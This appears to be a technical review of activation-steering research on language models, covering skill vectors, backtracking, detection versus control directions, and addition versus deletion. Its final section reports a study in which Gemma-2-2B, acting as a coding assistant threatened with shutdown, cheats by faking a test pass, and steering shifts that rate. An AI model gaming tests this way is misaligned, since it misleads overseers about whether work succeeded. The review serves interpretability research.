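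| Rating given to Maia-2 | No edit | Random features | Concept features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Steering adds 28.3 points at the lowest ratings and 1.3 at the highest. Karvonen's models show the same pattern, with large gains where the network is imitating bad play and very small ones where it is already playing well. This experiment also included a control, in which amplifying random features gained less than 2 points.

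At low ratings, steering achieved less than half the improvement that retraining the output layer did. The output layer can only reweight what is in the final activation, so the information needed for the best move was mostly there already. An output layer trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0% at the lowest. Retraining didn't improve skill in general, though. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each concept, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions about other concepts.

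Jiao and colleagues amplified between 1 and 20 features at once, so this experiment isn't single-direction steering. They chose both the number of features and the amplification factor separately for each concept and nearly every rating. Autoencoder features also aren't generally better for steering. In the 12-layer chess transformer, board edits built from them succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 88% for plain probe vectors. Karvonen's skill vector is much less specific, with one vector per layer for all positions, but it still recovered about half of the wins lost because of a random opening.

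## When adding a direction fails to produce the behavior

Adding the skill vector did little for chess models that already played about as well as they could. In the three failures in this section, the model had plenty of room to change, but adding a direction still didn't produce the intended behavior. A badly chosen steering strength can also cause failure, but the evidence in these cases points to other causes.

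### A base model that doesn't respond to the direction

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They often backtrack, dropping one approach partway through and trying another, typically after a word like "Wait". *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found that reasoning models write about twice as many sentences per response as ordinary models (27.6 against 14.4), and that backtracking makes up a larger share of those sentences.

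Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for a backtracking direction in a model before reasoning fine-tuning. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning that base model on a larger model's written reasoning. A vector from either model can be meaningful in both because one is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

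The reasoning model first answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked. The researchers then ran both models over these texts. For each model, they averaged the layer-10 activations from shortly before each backtracking sentence and subtracted the average over the full texts. The best positions were 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

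The base model's vector and the reasoning model's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and, in a space with this many dimensions, close to 0 for unrelated ones. Adding either vector made the reasoning model backtrack more, but neither made the base model backtrack at any strength the group tried.

The vector does more than promote the word "Wait". When Ward and colleagues projected the base model's layer-10 vector onto the output weights, it didn't favor "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did favor such words, but they were worse at inducing backtracking. Most likely, the base model already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, and fine-tuning trained the later layers to respond to it. The base model can be steered toward other behaviors, since Du and colleagues made it refuse harmless prompts.

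The comparison between the two models is not quite even, though, because the vector only has to make backtracking more frequent in the reasoning model but has to start it in the base model. Even random noise made the reasoning model write "Wait" somewhat more often, though the backtracking vector had a much larger effect. The score is also just the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm". The researchers found that about 83% of the sentences flagged this way were real backtracking, but that check would miss any cases where the base model reconsidered in other words.

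Ward and colleagues also suggest that several directions act together. In unedited text from the reasoning model, the component along their vector was often high where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked where the component was low. The vector also worked only at moderate strengths, not small ones. Both observations would make sense if the model combined several cues and this direction carried only one of them. Then the base model might fail to backtrack because the other cues are missing, rather than because its later layers can't respond.

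In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) later tested a more flexible edit on the same pair of models and on several smaller ones. For each base model, they trained 5 to 15 vectors, each for one kind of reasoning step, to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token. The base model then writes the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text. Wherever the two models predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add, and a small extra network sets the strength. The table shows how much of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models this method closed on two sets of math problems, for the four most relevant pairs.

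| Base model | How the reasoning model was trained | Gap closed, GSM8K | Gap closed, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | −3% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | −3% | 1% |

Across all nine pairs, the edit closed about 76% of the gap when the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning and about 11% when it was trained by distillation. Venhoff and colleagues attribute this to the difference in training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts, so it mostly teaches the model when to use steps it can already perform. Distillation trains a model to imitate another, which may use steps that the model being trained can't yet perform.

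For the Llama pair, even specially trained vectors with well-chosen timing did not help. This makes it less likely that Ward and colleagues failed because they had a poor vector or too few vectors, and more likely that the base model lacks the necessary computation. The evidence is not conclusive, however. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have missed vectors that would have worked, and they measured math accuracy rather than backtracking.

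The results for the two small Qwen models show that steering can bring out abilities in a base model with under 3 billion parameters, but they are not evidence that adding one fixed vector would be enough. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding the vectors at random positions closed none of the gap, and replacing them with random vectors of equal size made the model perform worse than it did with no edit.

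### A direction that detects but doesn't control

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a chat model with about 2 billion parameters, 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly, scoring every invented entity above every real one. Yet the model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

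Adding the difference-in-means vector, fake minus real, made the model refuse less and fabricate more, even though this vector also separated the two sets perfectly. Adding it had seemed the obvious fix because it was supposed to make the model treat the entity as fake and decline to answer.

A toy example shows how adding a direction can fail to produce refusal. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal when the second coordinate of the activation is high. Activations for real entities average (0, 0), and those for fake entities average (3, −1). The difference, (3, −1), separates the two groups easily because of the first coordinate, but adding it lowers the second coordinate and makes refusal less likely.

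Measurements in Gemma are consistent with this. At the last layer, activations for fake entities lay further along one detection direction than those for real entities, but less far along a direction that promotes refusal. EleutherAI's argument for the difference in means does not guarantee an effect on refusal, because it concerns the experimenter's labels, "fake" and "real".

The choice of examples may have contributed to the failure. In the experiments of Arditi and colleagues, the model refused most of the harmful prompts, so harmfulness and refusal went together. Gemma answered most of the fake questions with fabrications, so the average over those questions mostly reflects states in which the model is about to make something up. Comparing fake questions that the model refused with ones it answered would be a fairer test of whether a difference in means can produce refusal.

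Another difference-in-means vector for this distinction did have some effect in the same model. Che and Li computed it at the last token of the entity's name. Setting it to its natural values shifted answers toward "I don't know", but only by about a quarter of the normal difference between known and unknown entities.

#### Detectors that do control

Some directions chosen only for detection do affect behavior. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched the base version of Gemma 2 2B for sparse autoencoder features that respond to names the model doesn't recognize. They then added the direction of one such feature to the chat version's activations. On 100 questions about unknown entities, the refusal rate rose to nearly 100%, while 10 random features gave much lower rates. But the added vector was about twice as long as the activation. Galeone and colleagues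 used about a fifth of the activation's length at each of six layers, so the two results don't directly conflict.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined how often detection and control coincide in Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. They sampled 100 autoencoder features from every layer and gave each two scores. The input score measures whether the words that activate the feature match the words its direction would promote at the output. The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes those promoted words likely after a neutral opening such as "In my experience,".

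Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. High input scores were common in the first half of the network, and high output scores in the last third. One layer-8 feature, for example, responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect on the text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if completing "primary school". A layer-22 feature for "hair", whose input score was zero, could make the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

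Keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled the number of target words in the generated text. The target behavior was only using certain words, which is easier to produce than most of the behaviors discussed here, but the experiment shows why searching for the best detector can lead to a poor steering vector, especially in early layers.

#### A partial repair

Galeone and colleagues had more success with directions built from the model's output weights. Each token has its own vector of output weights, and moving the final activation along that vector makes the token more likely. They built a refusal direction from the average vector for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" minus the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". They built a second detection direction the same way, from cautious openers such as "Unfortunately" minus confident ones such as "The" and "Paris".

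Adding this second detection direction reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40% on 100 fake questions, with no refusals on 50 real ones. The researchers then rotated it by 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. In the formula below, r is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction, scaled to length one:

v = cos(15°) × detection + sin(15°) × r ≈ 0.97 × detection + 0.26 × r

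The rotated vector was tested on 115 new questions. On 30 questions with obviously invented names, refusals rose from 40% to 73%. On 30 harder ones, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", they rose from 13% to 60%. The model falsely refused only one of the 55 real questions.

These are large improvements over the unedited model, but the rotation may not have caused them. The 115-question test compared the rotated vector only with no edit, not with the unrotated detection direction. In an earlier trial on 20 fake questions, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave refusal rates between 80% and 90%, and the unrotated direction gave 85%. The rotation also started from the direction built from output weights, so it did not fix the difference-in-means vector that had backfired.

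#### Why output format was easier

For comparison, Galeone and colleagues tried to change how the same model formats its answers. When asked for JSON, a standard data format, Gemma always wrapped it in the markers that set off a block of code. The researchers subtracted the output weights for the code marker from those for an opening brace and added the resulting direction in layers 20 to 25. When the direction was added strongly enough, the markers disappeared from every reply to 32 arithmetic questions, and the answers remained correct. None of 100 random directions or 10 directions built from unrelated pairs of tokens did this.

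The component along this direction also predicted which format the model was about to use, so Galeone and colleagues present the direction as one that both detects and controls the format. Close to the output, a direction that works does both almost by construction. The component along it is roughly the model's preference for one token over the other, so it predicts the next token, and increasing it changes that preference. When the researchers instead computed a format direction from activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked.

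The experiment shows that a single direction can produce a new behavior in a small model when the behavior depends on one early choice of token. Refusal is similar because it has stock openings. But backtracking and answering a medical question correctly also depend on many later steps.

#### Why the cosine doesn't predict steerability

Galeone and colleagues considered the cosine between the detection and refusal directions as a possible way to predict which good detectors will fail to control a behavior. The cosine was 0.12 for the detection direction built from output weights and −0.06 for the difference-in-means vector. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02.

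The first value ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers treat this consistency as a signature of the gap between detection and control. A simpler explanation is that the two word lists overlap. Both directions promote "I" and suppress "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If the output weights of all these tokens were perpendicular and equally long, that overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The agreement among models may therefore reflect the choice of words more than how the models work.

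Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine doesn't predict whether steering will work. For output format, the cosine between the direction computed from activations and the direction that controls the behavior was also near chance, even though the controlling direction worked perfectly. Gemma's two detection directions had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there is no single detection direction to compare with. The cosine doesn't predict the unedited model's behavior either. Llama-3.2-1B had a value of 0.20 and refused every fake question, while Gemma had 0.12 and usually fabricated an answer.

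*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports similarly low cosines in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probe directions for the values a text emphasizes had cosines of 0.01 to 0.09 with the matching steering directions, no higher than chance.

Galeone and colleagues suggest reversing the test by checking whether the direction that controls a behavior also detects it. The format direction did so almost perfectly, while the refusal direction was a mediocre detector of fake entities. The idea is a hypothesis based on only two behaviors, and the test requires a control direction that already works. The output score used by Arad and colleagues is more practical because it needs only one trial edit.

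### A direction entangled with the task

In the third case, the edit clearly changed the model's answers but didn't improve them. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. No comparable experiment on a small model is available, so this result may not hold for models under 3 billion parameters.

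The model answered each of about 10,000 training questions ten times. Liu sorted the wrong answers into those with factual errors, those with sound facts but faulty logic, and cases of "overthinking", in which the model answered the same question correctly in at least six of the ten attempts. Overthinking is a promising target for steering because the model can evidently answer these questions correctly. Choosing the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on the test questions by 7.4 percentage points.

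A linear probe distinguished overthinking from the other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "not overthinking". It identified only about a third of the overthinking cases. A probe that distinguished overthinking from correct answers was more accurate, at 81.5%.

Liu then tried 29 ways of steering with fixed vectors, including difference-in-means vectors, probe directions, edits at several layers, and combinations of up to five directions. None reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions, and most changed it by less than two points. The edits were strong enough to change between 38% and 56% of the answers in the runs Liu examined closely, but they introduced at least as many errors as they corrected.

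#### The shared component

The difference-in-means vectors for the three types of error were very similar, with an average cosine of 0.82. Liu calculates that about 88% of each one lies along a shared component, which roughly separates correct answers from incorrect ones of any type. Adding this shared component reduced accuracy by 12.1 points, from 65.1% to 53.0%, even though each vector points from wrong answers toward right ones.

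Deleting the overthinking direction at layer 16 also reduced accuracy, by 3.6 points, while deleting ten random directions made almost no difference on average. Liu argues that the direction is entangled with computation the model needs for the task. Adding a fixed amount of it moves that computation away from the correct value for the current question, even if the move resembles a correction on average.

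Overlap alone doesn't predict damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, the overthinking vector shared about as much with the other errors as it did in Llama, but adding the shared component changed accuracy by only +0.5 points. Liu also accepts that the direction might itself be a necessary part of correct reasoning, rather than entangled with something separate. Under either explanation, changing the component should do harm.

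The vectors may also have failed partly because of when Liu took the activations. Most came from the last token of a finished answer, after the mistake had happened. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, identified overthinking only 54.4% of the time, against 50% for chance. The vectors may therefore represent the result of a mistake rather than its cause. Liu did try vectors taken from the end of the question, but they gained at most 1.6 points, which could easily be chance.

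As a control, Liu used the same code to steer refusal. Refusals rose from 4 to 9 out of 50 borderline prompts, a small effect, but one that shows the edit worked. Liu also points out that the refusal direction is almost entirely separate from the shared component, whereas the overthinking direction is not. This is weak evidence that separateness made refusal steerable, because the shared component is an average that includes the overthinking vector, and almost any unrelated direction would be separate from it.

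The best evidence for entanglement comes from Liu, who trained a small network to compute the size and direction of each edit from the activation itself, instead of adding a fixed vector. The edits raised accuracy by 2.8 points, fixing 140 answers and breaking 104. This suggests that some of the errors can be corrected at that layer, but that the necessary change differs from one question to the next. However, the gain is small and came from a single trained network.

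The probe was still useful without steering for filtering out unreliable answers, which only requires the direction to detect errors, not correct them. When Liu used a probe for correctness to discard the least reliable 40% of answers, accuracy on the rest was 5.5 points higher.

### Telling the causes apart

All three failures can look the same at first, because in each one the direction separates the examples well but adding it doesn't produce the behavior. Three tests would help to tell them apart in a new case. The table lists the results expected under each explanation.

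| Likely cause | Same vector in a sibling model that shows the behavior | New vector trained to cause the behavior in the original model | Original task performance under the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later computation is missing | Increases the behavior | Still fails | Mostly unchanged |
| Direction detects but doesn't control | Has no effect or backfires | Works | Often unchanged |
| Direction is entangled with the task | Probably does harm there too | Works only if it avoids the shared part | Falls more than with a random vector |

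The sibling should come from the same base model, as in the experiment by Ward and colleagues. A vector from an unrelated model would be meaningless, since the two residual streams don't share directions. Testing the sibling on inputs where it rarely shows the behavior also helps. Otherwise, success may only mean that a behavior the sibling already had was easy to amplify.

When steering fails, training a new vector is the best way to tell whether the model lacks the necessary computation or the direction was badly chosen. Venhoff and colleagues did this for the Llama pair, and their vectors failed, which supports the first explanation. In Gemma, directions built from output weights produced refusals, so the model could refuse and the difference-in-means vector was at fault. A failed search is less conclusive than a successful one because a better vector may exist.

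If the original model shows the behavior on some inputs, one can also copy the whole activation from such an input into a matched one that lacks it. In Gemma 2 2B-IT, Che and Li compared questions that used an entity's common name with the same questions using a rare alias. Copying the full activation at one position from the common-name questions into the alias questions raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying the value of a single "known entity" feature had no effect. The later layers could therefore use what was stored at that position, but the single feature didn't contain enough of it. This test isn't possible for a base model that never backtracks, so the sibling is needed there.

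The most direct test for suspected entanglement is to remove the shared component from the vector and steer with what remains. If the behavior then appears without a loss of accuracy, the overlap was the problem. If accuracy recovers but the behavior still doesn't appear, the remaining part of the direction probably detects the behavior without causing it.

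## Why deletion and addition can disagree

A model may depend on a direction for a behavior even if adding that direction fails to produce the behavior. In other cases, adding a direction produces the behavior, but deleting it changes nothing. Either result can be correct, and a unit with just two inputs can give both.

### A unit with two signals

Suppose a unit in a late layer receives two signals, a and c, each 0 or 1, and fires when their sum exceeds a threshold. The model shows the behavior whenever the unit fires. The experimenter has found the direction that carries a, but she doesn't know about c.

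If the threshold is 1.5, the unit needs both signals. Deleting *a* on an input that has both lowers the sum from 2 to 1 and stops the behavior, but adding *a* on an input that has neither raises the sum only to 1, which isn't enough to produce it. If the threshold is 0.5, either signal is enough. Adding *a* then produces the behavior, but deleting *a* doesn't stop it as long as *c* is present.

| Threshold | Both signals present, then delete a | Neither signal present, then add a |
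|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 → 1, behavior stops | 0 → 1, still no behavior |
| 0.5 | 2 → 1, behavior continues | 0 → 1, behavior appears |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes these two cases as an AND gate and an OR gate. Its example of an AND gate is a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. Deleting the copied "Nobel" stops the completion, but adding it at the position of some other word doesn't produce "Prize".

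*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third arrangement, in which the output is the sum of the signals. Deleting and adding a direction have equal and opposite effects only in this arrangement.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the threshold. At a threshold of 1.5, adding a is enough to produce the behavior if c is already 1 on the inputs that lack it. Even at a threshold of 0.5, deleting a stops the behavior if c is 0 on the inputs that show it. A direction is therefore necessary or sufficient only for a particular set of inputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that necessity is a claim about a specific input, whereas experiments usually report averages. If a deletion halves the rate of a behavior, the direction may be necessary on half of the inputs and irrelevant on the rest.

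A large enough edit can hide the difference between the two gates. With a threshold of 1.5, adding 2 units of a fires the unit without c, although a never exceeds 1 unless edited. Subtracting 2 units of a silences the unit with a threshold of 0.5, even when c is present.

Some earlier results look like one gate or the other. The refusal direction that Du and colleagues found in the fine-tuned Llama model was sufficient but mostly unnecessary for refusal, like input a at the lower threshold. The base model that never backtracked may have lacked a second signal that backtracking required.

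OR-type redundancy seems to be common. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found in a preliminary check that deleting a single autoencoder feature rarely changed the behavior tied to it. The paper explains that several features may share one representation and that the model can read the same information at more than one token. Adding a feature's direction avoids both problems, so the study used addition and subtraction instead of deletion.

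Jiang measured redundancy in four-layer networks that track whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Deleting the direction a probe had found reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Erasing almost 100 of the transformer's 128 dimensions, chosen by refitting the probe after each deletion, removed about 95% of its accuracy above chance. Erasing the same number of random dimensions barely lowered its accuracy.

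### Swapping values between matched inputs

In most steering experiments, the addition and the deletion differ in size, in the layers they affect, or both. Che and Li designed a test in which the two edits match. They pair a target input, where the behavior is common, with a comparison input, where it is less common. In their main experiment, the behavior is abstention, meaning that the model says it isn't sure, says it can't answer, or disputes the question instead of answering. The target asks about an entity the model doesn't know, such as an obscure film, and the comparison asks the same type of question about one it does know.

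The direction is the difference in means between unknown and known entities, taken at layer 15 on the last token of the entity's name. Che and Li computed it from entities that don't appear in the test. Installation copies the component's value from the target into the comparison input, and removal copies it the other way. They express each effect as a fraction of the natural contrast, which is the difference in abstention between unedited target and comparison inputs:

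installation = (comparison inputs after the edit − comparison inputs unedited) / natural contrast

removal = (target inputs unedited − target inputs after the edit) / natural contrast

A value of 1 means the edit accounts for the whole natural difference. Within each pair, both edits change the component by the same amount in opposite directions, at the same layer and token. Unequal edit strength, which complicated the chess comparison, therefore can't explain a gap between the two fractions.

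Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct abstained on 120 of 400 questions about known entities and 299 of 400 about unknown ones, a contrast of 179 questions. Installation raised abstentions on known entities from 120 to 280, so the installation fraction is 160/179, or 0.89. Removal lowered abstentions on unknown entities from 299 to 287, so the removal fraction is 12/179, or 0.07.

Che and Li also ran a test they call downstream rescue. They edit the target input at an earlier layer, which reduces both the component and the behavior. With that edit still in place, they restore the component to its natural value at the later layer and see how much of the behavior returns:

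rescue = (behavior after restoring − behavior after the earlier edit) / (unedited behavior − behavior after the earlier edit)

In Llama, an edit at layer 12 cut abstentions from 299 to 249. Restoring the component at layer 15 raised the count to 262, recovering 13 of the 50 lost abstentions (26%).

Removal can fail to reveal a dependence when another signal carries the same information, and rescue can fail to reveal one when several signals must be present together. Che and Li therefore measure how much the model uses a feature by the larger of the two fractions.

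| What the edit changes | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B-IT | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| One "unknown entity" feature | Gemma 2 2B-IT | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| One "known entity" feature | Gemma 2 2B-IT | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| 147 features for subject–verb agreement | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

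The two single features, which are the autoencoder features that Ferrando and colleagues identified, had little effect in either direction. With 148 pairs, each fraction depends on a net change of two to eight answers, and all four confidence intervals include zero. The apparent asymmetry of the "known entity" feature, 0.05 against 0.20, may therefore just be noise. Adding the "unknown entity" feature's direction can make the model abstain on most questions about unknown entities, but only when the addition is far beyond the feature's natural range.

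Installation and removal can match, as they did for the agreement features. Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, has to prefer "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Che and Li measured this preference as the difference between the two verbs' logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Without intervention, the difference was −3.2 for plural subjects and +4.1 for singular ones. Installing the singular values on plural subjects raised it to +3.7, and removal had almost the same effect in reverse.

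But the edit covers 147 features at six points in the network, and the behavior is a choice between two words, so this result isn't evidence about a single direction. The result also depends on how the edit writes the features into the residual stream. A second method matched the requested feature values more closely, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56, while removal stayed high at 0.98.

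### Why Llama and Gemma show opposite patterns

In Llama, installing the direction is nearly sufficient for abstention, but removing it has little effect. In Gemma, removing it eliminates more than half of the contrast, but installing it produces only about a quarter. The 95% intervals for installation and removal don't overlap in either model. In Llama, they are 0.84 to 0.95 for installation and 0.02 to 0.12 for removal. The gap is less certain in Gemma, where they are 0.12 to 0.42 for installation and 0.46 to 0.77 for removal.

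The simplest explanation is that Llama has other signals that an entity is unfamiliar, any of which can lead it to abstain, while Gemma needs both this signal and something the direction doesn't carry in order to abstain. The researchers built both vectors the same way, for the same concept and at the same layer number and token, so the asymmetry doesn't follow from the concept or the difference-in-means method. It could come from the models' size or training, or from layer 15 being at a different relative depth in each.

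The rescue results fit this reading for Gemma but not for Llama. If Gemma's earlier edit also weakened the second signal, restoring only one of the two would do little, and rescue was just 0.09. In Llama, the earlier edit could stop an OR gate only by switching off every signal that feeds it. Restoring one signal should therefore bring back almost all of the behavior, but it brought back only 26%. The layer-12 edit may have disrupted something else that abstention requires, or Llama's computation may not resemble a simple gate.

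### Self-repair

Another possible reason for Llama's small removal effect, suggested by Che and Li, is that later layers compensated for the edit. Researchers call this self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that deleting one attention layer's output could cause another layer to make up part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from that work, which leaves a smaller but still visible effect.

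Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing in individual attention heads. Their models included Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. They replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared how much the correct next token's logit fell with how much the head had directly contributed to it. If a head contributed 0.5 but the logit fell by only 0.2, the rest of the network had repaired 0.3.

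Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair was larger than the original contribution, so the prediction improved after the deletion.

Part of the effect comes from normalization. Before turning the residual stream into an output, models normalize it, roughly by dividing it by its length. For example, an activation of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Deleting the first component gives (0, 4), which has length 4 and becomes (0, 1). The deletion makes everything else 25% larger, including any other support for the same behavior. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization could account for about 30% of the repair they measured.

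They traced another part to a few neurons in late layers that normally oppose the head's output and do so less once that output is removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this opposition explains self-repair in general. On their account, the neurons oppose the signal all along, and deleting the signal also removes their opposition, without anything switching on in response.

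To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied one or two neurons that account for much of the verdict when models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. They set these neurons to values between those for a true statement and those for its false counterpart, and measured how 81 later components responded. For 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict changed roughly linearly, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. The same was true of seven of the ten attention heads they could test in GPT-2 Small, all of them counterweights.

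If self-repair works this way, it can't explain a gap like Llama's. Suppose a signal adds 10 to a behavior's score and a counterweight subtracts 4. Deleting the signal then lowers the score by only 6, and adding it where it was absent raises the score by only 6. A counterweight proportional to the signal therefore weakens both edits equally. To reduce removal to 0.07 and leave installation at 0.89, the repair would have to weaken removal much more than installation, for instance through a backup that becomes active only when the main signal drops. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task with a one-word answer, so their results don't rule out such backups elsewhere.

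Most of these experiments delete the output of a head or neuron, not a direction in the residual stream. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) comes closer, studying models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. It deleted a single direction during only the second loop of one such model, Ouro, and none of the model's answers changed, because later loops rebuilt the missing content. In another looped model, Huginn, deleting a direction only in the last stretch of computation had exactly the same effect as deleting it throughout. A deletion may therefore appear to do nothing because later computation restores what was removed.

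Later layers can also counteract an addition. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked an added vector through a language model and found that its component shrank exponentially over the following layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer almost completely reversed some directions and strengthened others by about half, so two vectors of equal length can have very different effects.

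When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer partly restored it, especially early in the network. The correction began to weaken when they more than doubled the output. That could give strong addition an advantage over deletion, because an experimenter can increase an addition until the correction fails but can't delete more than is there. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is one reason steering often requires very large vectors, but they didn't test it.

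### Unequal scope and size

Two edits often disagree because they aren't comparable. Che and Li computed a refusal direction for Gemma 2 2B-IT from prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or to refuse. They then removed that direction in three ways, using the same 100 prompts each time.

| Edit | Where | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Set component to its average on answered prompts | One layer, one token | −6 points |
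| Set component to zero | One layer, one token | −5 points |
| Delete component | All layers and tokens | −45 points |

Setting the component to its average on refused prompts at a single layer and token raised refusal by 29 points. So when the two edits had the same scope, the direction was much better at producing refusal than at suppressing it. Comparing this local edit with deletion everywhere, as many studies in effect do, would have suggested the opposite, because deletion everywhere lowered refusal by 45 points.

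Deletion and addition can disagree, probably because later layers and other tokens can restore the component after a local deletion. Even a deletion that clearly works can leave some of the behavior in place. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), deleting a direction cut the behavior linked to it from 21 to 9 of 50 responses in one run and from 23 to 5 in another, while deleting a random direction made almost no difference.

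The size of a deletion can vary too. Ahmad and colleagues put every edit on a scale where +1 is a component's unedited value and −1 is its value on the matched input with the opposite property. If m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the matched input's value minus the unedited one, then setting the component to v corresponds to

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

If a component is 5 on an input with the behavior and 2 on its match, m is 3.5 and Δ is −3. Setting the component to zero gives λ = −2.3, well past the matched input's value. If the two values are 5 and 4, setting it to zero gives λ = −9. The size of a deletion relative to the natural difference therefore varies from one input to the next. This wasn't the problem in the refusal experiment, where zeroing the component and removing it gave nearly the same result.

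But matching the scope doesn't always make the effects equal. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct harmless questions with two options, A and B. One version of each prompt asked for the answer, and the other told the model to withhold it. The researchers then copied whole activations, not just one component, between the two versions.

When Liu and colleagues copied the activation at the final token from the answering version into the withholding version, the model gave the correct answer every time. The reverse copy produced no refusals, and the model answered correctly half of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When they copied the activations at the last three tokens instead, the model gave no correct answers, and 84% of responses were refusals.

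The difference in output length probably explains some of this. A single letter depends mostly on the state at the final token, whereas a refusal has to continue over many tokens. But length doesn't fully explain how instructions take effect, since copying the state at a single token, in one direction or the other, could switch on or off the effect of a prompt telling the model to give the wrong letter.

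Liu and colleagues also computed the average difference between the withholding and answering activations. This direction accounted for 84% to 89% of the differences at the layers they examined, but adding it was better at stopping answers than at producing refusals. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, adding or deleting the corresponding direction did very little. So a direction can account for most of the difference between two states without being enough to move the model from one to the other.

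### Cheating in Gemma 2 2B

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, reports that addition changed a behavior that suppression did not, which looks like the reverse of the usual pattern. The study put Gemma-2-2B in the role of a coding assistant that had failed a test seven times and would be shut down if it failed again. The model could try to solve the problem or cheat by setting a variable that faked a pass.

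Without steering, the model cheated in 26% of 50 responses. Adding a "calm and confident" direction at layer 17, at 15% of the activation's norm, raised this to 44%. Subtracting the same direction lowered it to 4%. A second direction came from a probe trained to predict cheating from the activations during a response. Subtracting that direction at every token in layer 20 did not consistently reduce cheating.

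Subtracting the emotion direction suppressed cheating. So did subtracting a direction based on stories about authorized and unauthorized actions, which lowered the cheating rate by 5 to 45 points in most of the scenarios tested. These results are hard to reconcile with the post's explanation that adding a direction works and suppressing one doesn't. The edits that failed used different directions at a different layer. A better explanation is that the probe's direction detected cheating without controlling it, as with the fake-entity direction in the same family of models. Adding the probe's direction and deleting the emotion direction would have tested this, but the study did neither.

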